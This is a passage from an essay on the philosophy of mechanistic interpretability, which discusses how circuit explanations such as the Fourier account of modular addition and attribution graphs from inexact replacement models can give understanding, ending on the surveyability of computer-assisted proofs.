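Khalifa thinks the distinction has little philosophical importance. In *Is understanding explanatory or objectual?* (Khalifa, 2013), he argues that Kvanvig fails to show that objectual understanding cannot be reduced to explanatory understanding, and he proposes a way to reduce it. On this view, someone who understands a whole subject simply has a great deal of explanatory understanding of it.

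This is more plausible than it may sound, because Khalifa counts the relations between explanations as well as the explanations themselves. Someone might study a hundred circuits separately and never notice that the attention heads that check whether a banana is yellow also check whether 18+5=23. Kvanvig could say that this person lacks an overall grasp of the network. Khalifa could answer that they lack one more explanation, of why the network treats the two tasks alike. His answer works whenever the missing connection explains something. It is less convincing for conceptual connections, such as the comparison of a feature for the digits 6 and 9 to an entry in an addition table. This comparison helps people organise what they know about the network, but it does not obviously explain any further behaviour.

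On either view, the researcher with the addition diagram is far from understanding the network. She has at most an explanation of one answer and cannot connect it even to the neighbouring sum.

### Are the explanations already in the network?

Some interpretability researchers base their account of explanation on the network rather than on the person studying it. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. It defines mechanistic interpretability partly by its aim of producing ontic explanations, which refer to things that really exist inside the network.

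The term comes from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who contrasted ontic accounts of explanation with epistemic ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics find this contrast unclear, since knowledge also has to fit the world. It is clearer to ask whether a person who understands something grasps logical relations between their own beliefs or real relations that would exist even if nobody thought about them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's position fits the second option.

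Circuit experiments give this answer considerable support. The intervention on the Texas features, for example, revealed something about the network that did not depend on anyone's skills. The ontic view also easily explains why the story about carrying digits is wrong, however intelligible people find it, because the network contains no such procedure. De Regt needs a strict reading of empirical adequacy to reach the same result.

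The view largely leaves out what happens to the person. De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009), like Beisbart, stress that understanding always involves someone who understands, in the introduction to a collection on scientific understanding. If the explanation of 36+59 was in the network from the end of its training, it was there for months or years while no one understood how the network added. Extracting it did not help the researcher in the test case, even though she has the correct diagram in front of her.

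The philosopher John Greco's distinction between the object of understanding and its vehicle makes the gap easier to see. When someone uses a map of Manhattan to understand how the streets are laid out, the streets are the object and the map is the vehicle. For circuits, the mechanism in the network is the object and the attribution graph is the vehicle. Two graphs could describe the same mechanism equally correctly, one with a thousand features and the other with a dozen labelled groups. Both would refer to the same real things, but most people could reason only with the second. An account based only on whether an explanation refers to real parts of the network gives no reason to prefer the second graph.

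The word "extract" is also slightly misleading, because researchers make choices that depend on their readers. In the acronym example, the three features for "digital" were in the network, but researchers chose to group them in one box. Someone with a different question might have kept them separate.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly account for the reader with their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, roughly the conjecture that people can understand the explanations that matter. They argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless this conjecture is true. But whether people can understand an explanation depends on their training and concepts as well as on the network. Researchers could use de Regt's test to check the conjecture for one explanation and one group of readers at a time, by seeing whether those readers can predict what the network will do without calculating it.

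## Concepts that make circuits intelligible to specialists

If intelligibility depends on whether a theory suits its users' skills, as de Regt holds, people can make a subject more intelligible by developing better concepts for it, and circuit researchers have done a good deal of this. They rarely reason about individual weights, just as physicists rarely reason about individual molecules. The concepts they use instead help explain why an attribution graph means a lot to them but little to most other people.

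### The tools of circuit research

The most basic concept is that features are directions. Researchers picture a layer's activity at one token as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron, and a feature is more active the further the point lies in its direction. In superposition, the directions need not be exactly at right angles. A space with 100 dimensions has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that almost are, so a layer can have more features than neurons.

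Someone who has this concept can predict roughly, without calculating anything, what will happen if a researcher switches off one neuron in such a layer. Many features depend slightly on that neuron, so several unrelated behaviours should get slightly worse, but none should disappear. Someone who thought that each neuron stood for one concept would expect one behaviour to vanish and the rest to stay the same.

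In an attention head, queries and keys determine which tokens the head attends to, and the value and output weights determine what information it copies from them. Analyzing the two separately helps researchers explain induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and makes the model more likely to produce that following token again. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that marks each token with the identity of the one before it.

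Suppose a language model with induction heads receives the meaningless text "lamp seven orchard tin lamp". A researcher who knows what induction heads do will expect "seven" to become more likely as the next word, although the phrase "lamp seven" is probably not in the training text. Because where a head attends is separate from what information it moves, the researcher can also predict the effect of changing only the information. If they hold the head's attention fixed but replace the information at "seven" with the information for "violin", the model should favour "violin".

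Circuit motifs are arrangements that recur in different circuits. One example is a default response that other features suppress, as when features for familiar names suppress Claude's tendency to reply that it cannot answer. If Claude confidently invents facts about an unknown person, a researcher who knows this motif can start from the hypothesis that something wrongly suppressed the default.

### Adding on a circle

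The best-known example of a fully worked-out circuit requires some mathematics from outside the field in addition to these general concepts. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like the hours on a clock, so 50 + 80 gives 17 rather than 130.

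The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible problems. It quickly memorised these but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training problems, it rapidly learned to solve nearly all of the others too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues found wave-like patterns throughout the trained network's weights and activity. Using Fourier analysis, which breaks patterns into waves of different frequencies, they showed that the network relied on only five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each frequency k arranges the numbers around a circle, with each number k/113 of a full turn past the one before. The number a therefore has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113.

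To add two numbers, the network has to combine their angles. According to Nanda and colleagues, it does so with two standard trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c a score, using a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer, because the angle on the left is then zero or a whole number of turns.

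For 50 + 80 at frequency 14, 50 has an angle of about 70.1° and 80 an angle of about 328.1°. The first identity gives 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528), or 0.786, and the second gives 0.619. These are the cosine and sine of 38.2°, which is the angle of 17, so 17 scores 1.

But 25 scores 0.998, because eight steps at this frequency make almost one full turn and bring 25 very close to 17. The other frequencies help separate the two. At frequency 35, for example, 25 is almost opposite 17 and scores −0.990. If all five frequencies counted equally, 17 would score 5 in total and 25 would score about 1.4.

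Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from its outputs made its predictions much worse, whereas removing everything else reduced its error by 70%. They found that 433 of the 512 neurons each closely followed a formula with a single frequency. Replacing each of these neurons' activity with its formula raised the error by only 3% and did not change the accuracy.

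### Who finds the explanation intelligible

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this work, calls the algorithm "completely understandable". That is true for a reader who knows Fourier analysis. Such a reader can see without calculation why the network needs several frequencies. The correct answer gets the highest score at every frequency, but the wrong answers that score almost as high differ from one frequency to another, so adding the waves makes the correct answer stand out.

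Most people are not in this position. Someone who last used a cosine at school could check the sum above with a calculator but would probably not see why removing a frequency makes the network more likely to give some wrong answers than others. The comparison with a clock helps, but an ordinary clock arranges the hours in only one way, so it doesn't explain why the network uses five arrangements.

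Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to study grokking, the network's sudden improvement on unseen examples. At each stage of training, they measured how well the network performed with only the five frequencies and how well it performed without them. The circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, before the improvement. The improvement came while weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, was removing the memorised answers. However, the researchers could not predict when the improvement would happen.

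Others have used the circle to design networks. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) predicts that a network will skip the long memorising phase if its design makes it hard to depart from a circular solution, for instance by forcing it to treat a + b and b + a alike. This prediction is close to what de Regt means by recognising a theory's consequences without exact calculation.

### The clock and the pizza

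Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks do not all seem to add in this way. They called adding angles the Clock, and found evidence of another procedure, the Pizza, in a version of the transformer with fixed, uniform attention. Both procedures start by placing the numbers on circles, but the Pizza takes the midpoint between two numbers instead of adding their angles.

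On a clock face, for example, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 10 and 6 all add up to 4, and their midpoints lie on the line that runs from 2 to 8 through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can find the sum by identifying the line closest to the midpoint. The points closest to each line form a pair of opposite slices, hence the name.

Anyone who can picture this can also see where it should fail. The numbers 11 and 5 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock, where all the lines cross. The numbers 12 and 6 have the same midpoint but a different sum, so the midpoint alone can't identify the answer. Zhong and colleagues trained their networks on addition modulo 59, where no two numbers are exactly opposite but some nearly are. When they restricted the Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every problem wrong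 when the two numbers were certain distances apart. With three circles, which have different weak points, its accuracy was 91.4%.

They also found networks that fit neither description. By their strict test, only about a third of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers left these for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), by contrast, describes the circle as a robust regularity across many studies of modular addition.

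More recently, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) suggested that the Clock and the Pizza are not really two procedures. The study compared hundreds of trained networks, grouping neurons by frequency rather than examining them one at a time. Networks with ordinary attention, which were supposed to follow the Clock, turned out to be almost the same as those with uniform attention. Even a Clock network published by Zhong and colleagues combined the two numbers in the way they had described for the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". They used addition modulo 59, so they did not test the original network directly, but its basic design was the same as that of the networks they studied.

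If they are right, the first explanation was correct about the circles, the frequencies and how the network scores its answers, but probably wrong that the network combines the two numbers using the procedure that seemed most natural to people.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* attributes to all these networks a shared solution based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a group of numbers, and only one number belongs to both groups. Since 113 is prime, a network cannot divide the problem up in exactly this way, but each frequency still picks out a group of neighbours on its circle. At frequency 14, for instance, 9, 17 and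 25 are neighbours. The network finds the number that belongs to the right group at every frequency.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the neurons work together. Each neuron gives a noisy signal, but neurons with the same frequency have evenly spread starting angles, so most of the noise cancels out, as in a majority vote.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains why training produces waves. In modular addition, increasing one of the two numbers by 1 shifts every answer along by one place, and waves are the patterns that keep their form under such shifts. The researchers derived this from the training data without assuming that waves would matter. They then applied the method to XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit, and observed the frequency the method predicted.

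### Words for a network's own concepts

Modular addition was a fortunate case, because mathematicians had developed the right concepts long before anyone trained a network. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that the right concepts will often be missing. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and conclude that we need new words, both to refer to machines' concepts and to convey some of ours to machines. A good new word should be general enough to use often but specific enough to be informative. People could then combine it with existing words.

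They tried this with the language model Gemma by adding a new word to its vocabulary. They trained only the numbers that represent this word, using pairs of better and worse responses, and left the rest of the model unchanged. One new word stood for ensuring that a response had the requested length. Gemma never met the length requirements they tested without this word, but met them much more often when it was used. A second word made its answers more varied.

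Both words taught the model a human concept. Only one experiment went in the other direction, with a word for Gemma's own concept of a good response. When the researchers used the word to ask for extremely good responses, Gemma gave them an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for responses that were extremely "not good". They noticed that one of the good responses was effusive and that Gemma often gave its lowest scores to refusals. These observations are a fairly small gain in understanding. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is different from knowing what it means, and a person could use their word to control Gemma with very little idea of what the word means to Gemma.

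They consider the objection that people can already describe any concept with existing words, if necessary at length. They reply that long descriptions are hard to use, and ask readers to imagine having to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one. The history of circuit research supports this reply. "Superposition", "induction head" and "grokking" are all new terms or old words with new meanings, and researchers would find it hard to work without them. But people coined these terms after finding something to describe, rather than training a word and then trying to discover its meaning.

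### Teaching a network's concepts to grandmasters

People can also learn a concept from examples, without having a word for it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach four of the world's best chess players concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers looked for directions in the network's activity that were associated with a plan over several moves. They kept those that were absent from human games and that helped another AI system choose the same moves as AlphaZero. For each concept, they selected chess positions to use as puzzles.

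Each grandmaster first solved some puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for them, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four players chose AlphaZero's move more often in the new puzzles, with their rates rising from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. One player called AlphaZero's plan to advance a pawn in front of its own king "not natural".

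These results are encouraging but weak. Each player solved only 12 to 16 puzzles at each stage, so the smallest improvement amounts to one puzzle. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. One concept, which involved valuing space over material, was apparently not learned at all. The player who studied it found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but not in another puzzle afterwards.

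The study fits de Regt's view that intelligibility depends on skill. Schut and colleagues chose top grandmasters because they expected them to generalise from a few positions, and an ordinary club player would probably have learned much less from the same material. However, the grandmasters learned only to use some of the network's concepts, while someone who explains a circuit must also understand how the network computes them.

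### When a familiar word says too much

Unlike a new word, a familiar label can suggest meaning that the feature lacks. Hewitt and colleagues discuss the "sentiment neuron", which OpenAI researchers found and named in 2017. Its activity matched the sentiment of film reviews and similar text reasonably well, but people who read the name are likely to assume much more, for example that the neuron responds to sarcasm as a person would. Hewitt and colleagues suggest writing "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has yet discovered.

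The word "feature" makes this mistake easier. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* points out that researchers use it both for a part of the network's activity and for the thing in the world that this part represents. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content. An intervention on "the Texas feature" shows what the vehicle does, but the content could still be the southern United States or a style of writing common in texts about Texas.

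A label is useful because it lets people predict what a feature will do in cases they have not examined, so a wrong label leads to wrong predictions. A made-up name avoids this danger but supports no predictions until people have learned how the feature behaves. It seems best to use a familiar word and record where it fails. For example, the record might note that a feature involved in recalling Michael Jordan's sport responds even more strongly to "synergy".

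Familiar words can mislead specialists too. The name "Clock" made it natural to assume that the network added angles as people do when they read a clock. Researchers corrected this assumption by comparing many networks in ways that did not depend on the word.

### Is it a weakness that only specialists understand?

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* says that the field aims mainly to produce insights for researchers and developers, not for the general public. On de Regt's account, this is normal. Physicists are considered to understand atoms even though few people can follow an explanation in quantum mechanics. The explanation of modular addition is more accessible than most of physics, because a student can learn the mathematics in a university course. People in other roles can often rely on a short summary of what the specialists found, provided other specialists can check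 it.

A more serious worry is that each circuit may need its own specialists. Superposition and induction heads are useful for studying many language models, but *A Toy Model of Universality* describes Fourier transforms as "elegant, but specific to the modular addition task". They do apply a little more widely, since *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* notes that multiplication modulo a prime number has the same kind of structure, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a network that does modular addition with images. But Fourier transforms would probably help little with a circuit for diagnosing an illness or judging an argument.

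Nanda and colleagues report that their analysis took a great deal of manual work, even though the network had one layer and did one task that mathematicians already understood completely. A large language model performs many tasks, and for some of them there may be no discipline that teaches the right concepts. An explanation of a circuit for such a task would then be unintelligible even to specialists until someone developed the concepts and others learned to use them.

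## Truth and approximation: can an inexact replacement model give understanding?

Specialists can find a diagram intelligible even if it is wrong about the network. Attribution graphs raise this worry because researchers calculate them from a replacement model, which only imitates the network. The worry amounts to the following argument:

1. A person understands why a network behaved as it did only if they grasp a true account of how it produced the behaviour.
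2. An attribution graph is an account of the replacement model.
3. The replacement model does not compute in the same way as the network.
4. The graph is therefore not a true account of the network.
5. So someone who has only the graph does not understand why the network behaved as it did.

Philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires truth, while researchers can measure how far the replacement model departs from the network. The weakest step is the inference to line 4, because an inaccurate model can support true statements. A street map shows roads much wider than they are, but people can still use it to tell correctly that two roads cross. Similarly, a graph gives a precise number for how strongly the "Digital" features influence the "DA" features, but researchers usually claim only that one group supports the other. That weaker claim could be true of the network even if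 the number is wrong.

### How far the replacement model departs from the network

Ameisen and colleagues compared the two in several ways.

| What they compared | Result |
|---|---|
| The most likely next token, after replacing every multi-layer perceptron | Same token on 50% of selected prompts (18-layer model) |
| The perceptrons' outputs and the imitations of them | Normalized error of about 11.5% (18-layer model) and 21.7% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
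| Influence from features and influence from errors, in one example graph | Completeness score 0.80, replacement score 0.61 (18-layer model) |
| One feature's influence on another in the graph, and the measured effect of switching the first one off | Rank correlation of 0.72 |
| The effects of the same internal change in both models, one layer later | Cosine similarity of about 0.8, normalized error of about 0.4 |

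The 50% figure comes from a hard test. The researchers used only prompts where the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. They also ran the replacement model without corrections, so errors in earlier layers carried into later ones. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still put the figure for complete replacement at about 50%.

The completeness and replacement scores depend on error nodes, which stand for whatever the replacement model failed to reproduce. Completeness is the share of a node's incoming influence that does not come from error nodes, averaged over the graph's nodes, with more weight on those that influence the output most. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt without passing through an error node. It is stricter because losses compound from step to step. If 80% of the influence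 survives each step, 64% survives two steps and 41% survives four.

Both scores in the table describe a single graph, for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". The researchers made the graph with a cross-layer transcoder, a replacement model in which a feature at one layer can write directly to all later ones. When they used per-layer transcoders, which imitate each layer separately, the graph had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Per-layer graphs tend to have longer paths, so errors can enter at more points.

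The correlation of 0.72 is the most direct evidence that the graphs are informative about the original network. On 20 prompts, the researchers switched off each feature in turn and checked whether later features changed as much as the graph implied. But they point out that some agreement is almost automatic, because with attention held fixed, one feature's direct effect on another follows from fixed arithmetic. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether the graph correctly predicts indirect effects.

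Some predictions fail in their details. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36+59, Claude answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 in the ones place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have produced an answer ending in 2, but Claude answered 91.

Agreement in the table's last comparison worsens over further layers. The effects gradually diverge in direction, and their size can become badly wrong. Larger replacement models imitate the network's ordinary activity more accurately, but they did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, so better imitation does not guarantee a better account of the mechanism.

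### Why an exact match is no evidence of mechanism

The replacement model's correction terms guarantee that it matches the original's outputs exactly on the chosen prompt, so the match is not evidence that the imitation is accurate. Suppose one number in a layer's true output is 10 and the imitation gives 7. The correction is 3, and the total is 10. If the imitation had given 2, the correction would have been 8 and the total would still be 10. Even an imitation that always gave 0 would match exactly, although its graph would contain no features.

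Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected model to an approximation of a curve near one point. The approximation matches the curve at that point but can differ from it even close by.

Sometimes a circuit consists mostly of error nodes, which correct for the replacement model's mistakes. When Claude refused a request to write malware that the user had disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a similar problem with circuits built from a related kind of feature. It reports that the circuits people actually interpreted had a faithfulness score of only 0.21, and that removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model.

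### Missing steps and invented ones

Ameisen and colleagues give an example of a mechanism that their own method hides. The prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" calls for the answer "Denmark". The per-layer graph contains a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph merges into features in the first layer. The cross-layer graph is much easier to read as a result, but it cannot show a loop that appears in the per-layer graph, where Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other through later layers.

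How much the omission matters depends on the question. Someone who asks why the model answered "Denmark" still learns that it moved from the city to the country. But someone planning to suppress the Denmark features halfway through the model would have no reason to expect the Copenhagen features to weaken, as they should if the loop is real. Ameisen and colleagues are cautious about whether it is, since the per-layer transcoders also only approximate the model.

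*Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues, 2026) avoids this uncertainty by using a tiny network whose weights were set by hand. The network outputs "true" only if the first two of its four inputs differ and the last two differ. Its first layer compares each pair, and its second layer combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. It had memorised the input combinations and wrote the final answer directly from the first layer. But the original network depends on the intermediate results, since it fails when the connection between its layers is cut.

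They trace the problem to how researchers train these models. Training penalises active features to keep the description sparse, but adds little penalty when an already active feature writes to more layers. A model can therefore incur a smaller penalty by skipping a step than by representing it. They acknowledge that a network with only 16 inputs makes memorisation unusually easy, and it may be much harder in a language model.

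They also found a possible case in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, which correctly continues a well-known software licence with the word "sell". The cross-layer graph suggests that the model simply memorised the text. The per-layer graph suggests that general features for lists of present-tense verbs contribute much of the prediction, with memorisation adding to it. Suppressing those verb features changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers made up. These results favour the per-layer account, but Lange and colleagues concede that they cannot be certain which graph is right.

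A replacement model can also add a mechanism that the network lacks. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), a transcoder was trained to imitate a layer that calculates absolute values, turning both 3 and −3 into 3. The layer does this with one neuron for positive numbers and another for negative numbers. When one input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a feature just for that input, although the layer treated it like any other.

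Olah thinks that having to match the network after every layer limits such errors in a transcoder. By analogy, two sorting programs with identical memory contents after every step would probably be the same program. The hand-built network shows that this safeguard can fail for cross-layer transcoders, because the imitation matched the network at both layers and still skipped a step.

### Are newer replacement models more accurate?

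Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) improved the training of cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base, a language model with about eight billion parameters, in *Cross-Layer TopK*. They fixed the total number of active features for each token but let training divide them among the layers. Their transcoders failed to capture 27.07% of the variation in the perceptrons' outputs, compared with 32.17% for the standard method. Averaged over 100 prompts, the replacement score rose from 0.589 to 0.617 and completeness from 0.897 to 0.902.

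These gains are modest, and comparing them with the 2025 figures would mean little because the models and prompts differ. Adding features alone also looks like a slow way to reduce the error. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features reduced the error by about 11%. If that trend continued well beyond the sizes they tested, halving the error would take roughly 76 times as many features.

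Other studies report much closer imitation, but on narrower tests. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters had the same top token as the original 98.7% of the time. The prompts came from the study's own memory tasks, so this figure is not comparable with the 50% on varied text chosen to be difficult. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 perceptrons in an image generator without corrections. The new images kept the composition and style of the originals and differed mainly in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

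Improving one measure can make another worse. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *The Circuits Research Landscape*, trained a replacement for GPT-2 to match the original's final predictions more closely. The KL divergence between the two models' predicted probabilities improved from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score worsened from 0.723 to 0.705. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, had found that adding a direct linear connection to transcoders improved the balance between interpretability and lost performance. In the GPT-2 tests, the same addition reduced reconstruction error but did not improve replacement scores.

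### Must an explanation be true?

The premise that the replacement model differs from the network is therefore true, and will probably stay true for some time. Whether the difference rules out understanding depends partly on whether understanding requires truth, a thesis called factivity.

Strict factivity, the view that an explanation gives understanding only if everything in it is true, is too demanding. It implies that an attribution graph gives no understanding, but also that much of science gives none. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) discusses the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume and temperature. The model behind the law treats molecules as perfectly elastic spheres that take up almost no space and do not attract one another. No such molecules exist, but a student who learns the law surely understands gases better than before.

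A more moderate version requires only the central claims to be true, as Beisbart's account of understanding does. This suits the Dallas circuit well, because the central claim is that Claude used Texas as an intermediate step, and the exact strength of each connection is a detail. It helps less with the software licence, because the two graphs differ on the central claim, which is whether the model relies on memory or on general knowledge of verbs.

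Elgin goes further and allows falsehoods a central place in understanding. Elgin calls a statement a "felicitous falsehood" if it is not true but gives people access to something important about its subject. The lookup tables in the addition circuit may be an example. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry, much as networks trained on modular addition use circles. Attribution graphs show lookup tables instead, because transcoders can "shatter" a smooth geometric structure into separate features. If the models do add this way, the lookup tables are partly a product of the method, but they still helped researchers find the separate paths for the sum's last digit and its approximate size.

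Elgin's view explains how a false description can be useful, but a useful description can also be badly misleading. Someone who took the lookup tables literally might expect Claude to have memorised each combination of digits independently, and might try to correct one without affecting the others. Researchers need evidence about what the description gets right before they can call it a felicitous falsehood.

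On Strevens's stricter test, a good idealisation distorts only factors that make no difference to the thing being explained, and the distortion can mark those factors as irrelevant. For example, the ideal gas law ignores the attraction between molecules, and a competent reader takes this to mean that attraction hardly matters here. Understood this way, the explanation's claims are true.

Physicists can tell when the ideal gas law's distortion is harmless by comparing it with the more accurate van der Waals equation, which includes the attraction between molecules and their size. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27°C in a 25-litre container, the two equations give pressures that differ by less than half a percent. In a half-litre container, the ideal gas law gives about 49 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation about 39.

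Nobody has an equivalent equation for a replacement model's errors. Researchers chose some of the model's simplifications, such as the fixed attention patterns, and know roughly what these leave out. But the reconstruction errors are whatever training failed to capture. An error node shows where something is missing and how much influence it has, but not what it is.

### Fleisher's defence and Rudin's objection

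Fleisher defends explanation models against what he calls the rationalization objection, which he finds in work by Cynthia Rudin and by Boris Babic and colleagues. They object to explaining one model with a second, simpler one that works differently and sometimes gives different answers. Babic and colleagues say this produces only "ersatz understanding". Rudin recommends starting with a model that people can understand wherever one performs equally well.

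Fleisher accepts that the two models differ but denies that this prevents understanding. His main example is LIME, which uses weighted sums of a few factors. He argues that its distortions work like scientific idealisations: they make the explanation simple enough to use, mark factors as unimportant, and direct attention to one causal pattern among many. To show how far an idealisation can depart from reality, he describes a model of why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours. It assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which allows biologists to isolate the long-term benefits of returning favours.

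The comparison is least convincing where LIME marks factors as unimportant. Physicists ignore molecular attraction because they have independent evidence that it hardly matters. When LIME gives a factor no weight, the user may have no evidence beyond that result that the factor is unimportant. Fleisher acknowledges that different explanation methods often disagree about which factors mattered in the same decision.

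Fleisher also considers the objection that if nobody understands the original system, nobody can be sure the explanation is right. He replies that scientists are in the same position with subatomic particles and the climate, and that they judge their models by how well these predict and explain. This is a good reply, and it fits attribution graphs better than it fits LIME. LIME's weighted sum has no counterpart inside the system, whereas a graph identifies internal steps that researchers can suppress in the original network. But Fleisher's defence shows only that an inexact model can give understanding, and whether a particular graph does so has to be established case by case.

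Rudin's recommendation makes sense for something like a loan system, if a short formula predicts repayment as well as a black-box model does. Researchers have no comparably simple substitute for a language model. A replacement model that often predicts a different next word cannot yet be used in place of the original.

### Does anyone know which errors are harmless?

Researchers sometimes know enough to trust a particular claim drawn from an inexact replacement model. In the Dallas case, replacing the Texas features with California features shows that the state plays a role in the original model, whatever else the replacement model gets wrong. But such tests are coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually change several features at once and choose the layer where the effect is largest. They often have to push features to negative values because switching them off has too little effect. A successful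 test is therefore much better evidence for the direction of an influence than for its strength.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, built a replacement model by keeping only the most active neurons in each layer of the original network and training a linear adjustment to their combined output. This model reconstructed the layers' outputs much less accurately than transcoders did, but its final predictions were closer to the original's, so some reconstruction error evidently has little effect on what the network predicts.

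Shabalin and Piotrowski's work also suggests which features deserve more trust. Transcoder features that closely match a single neuron in the original model tend to reappear when researchers train the transcoder again, and they respond to small changes much as the original layer does. Most other features do neither. The features that match a neuron accounted for more than half of all feature activity in the later layers of many models but were much rarer in early layers. These results come from per-layer transcoders, so they may not carry over to the graphs of Claude. An error that leaves the prediction unchanged could also hide a step such as the Copenhagen–Denmark loop.

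Olah proposes training transcoders to respond to small changes as the original layer does. In the absolute-value example, this removed the invented feature. He does not want a perfect match, because if a network spreads one feature over ten neurons, changing those neurons also slightly affects other features that share them. He regards these side effects as a product of superposition that an explanation should leave out. This begins to explain which errors are harmless, but Olah presents the idea as preliminary and gives no procedure for separating the side effects from real mechanisms in a large model.

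Nobody can yet tell which of a graph's errors are harmless. On Strevens's 2013 account, a person does not need to know this to understand, so a researcher could understand why Claude gave an answer without being able to show that the errors do not matter. Beisbart and Khalifa, however, both give weight to the person's evidence. Their standard is more useful for anyone who plans to act on a graph, because the graph alone does not show whether a claim is a lucky guess or well tested.

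By that standard, an inexact replacement model can help someone understand a network, but only as far as tests on the original network support the claims they draw from the replacement. For the Copenhagen prompt, researchers could suppress the Denmark features halfway through the original network and see whether the later Copenhagen features weaken. If they do, the loop is probably real, and anyone who wants to change how the model recalls countries should know about it.

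## Surveyability: explanations with hundreds of parts

Researchers can test any single claim from an attribution graph on the original network, but one graph may contain tens of thousands of claims. Even if all of them were true, a reader might not be able to take them in. Philosophers of mathematics have argued about a similar problem since the 1970s, when mathematicians used a computer to prove the four color theorem and nobody could read the whole proof.

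### The proof that nobody could read

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions always differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof in 1977, and *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) summarises its strategy. Appel and Haken assumed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They listed arrangements of regions, at least one of which must occur in any map that needs five colours. They then showed that no map containing one of these arrangements can be the smallest that needs five, which contradicts the assumption. A failed proof from 1879 had used the same strategy with four cases, but Appel and Haken needed more than a thousand and had to use a computer to work through them.

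The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this changed what a proof is. Mathematicians had expected proofs to be surveyable, meaning that a person can take in and check the whole proof. Nobody could check the computer's calculations in a lifetime. People who accept the theorem therefore rely on evidence that the machine works properly, and Tymoczko concluded that they know the theorem is true partly by experiment.

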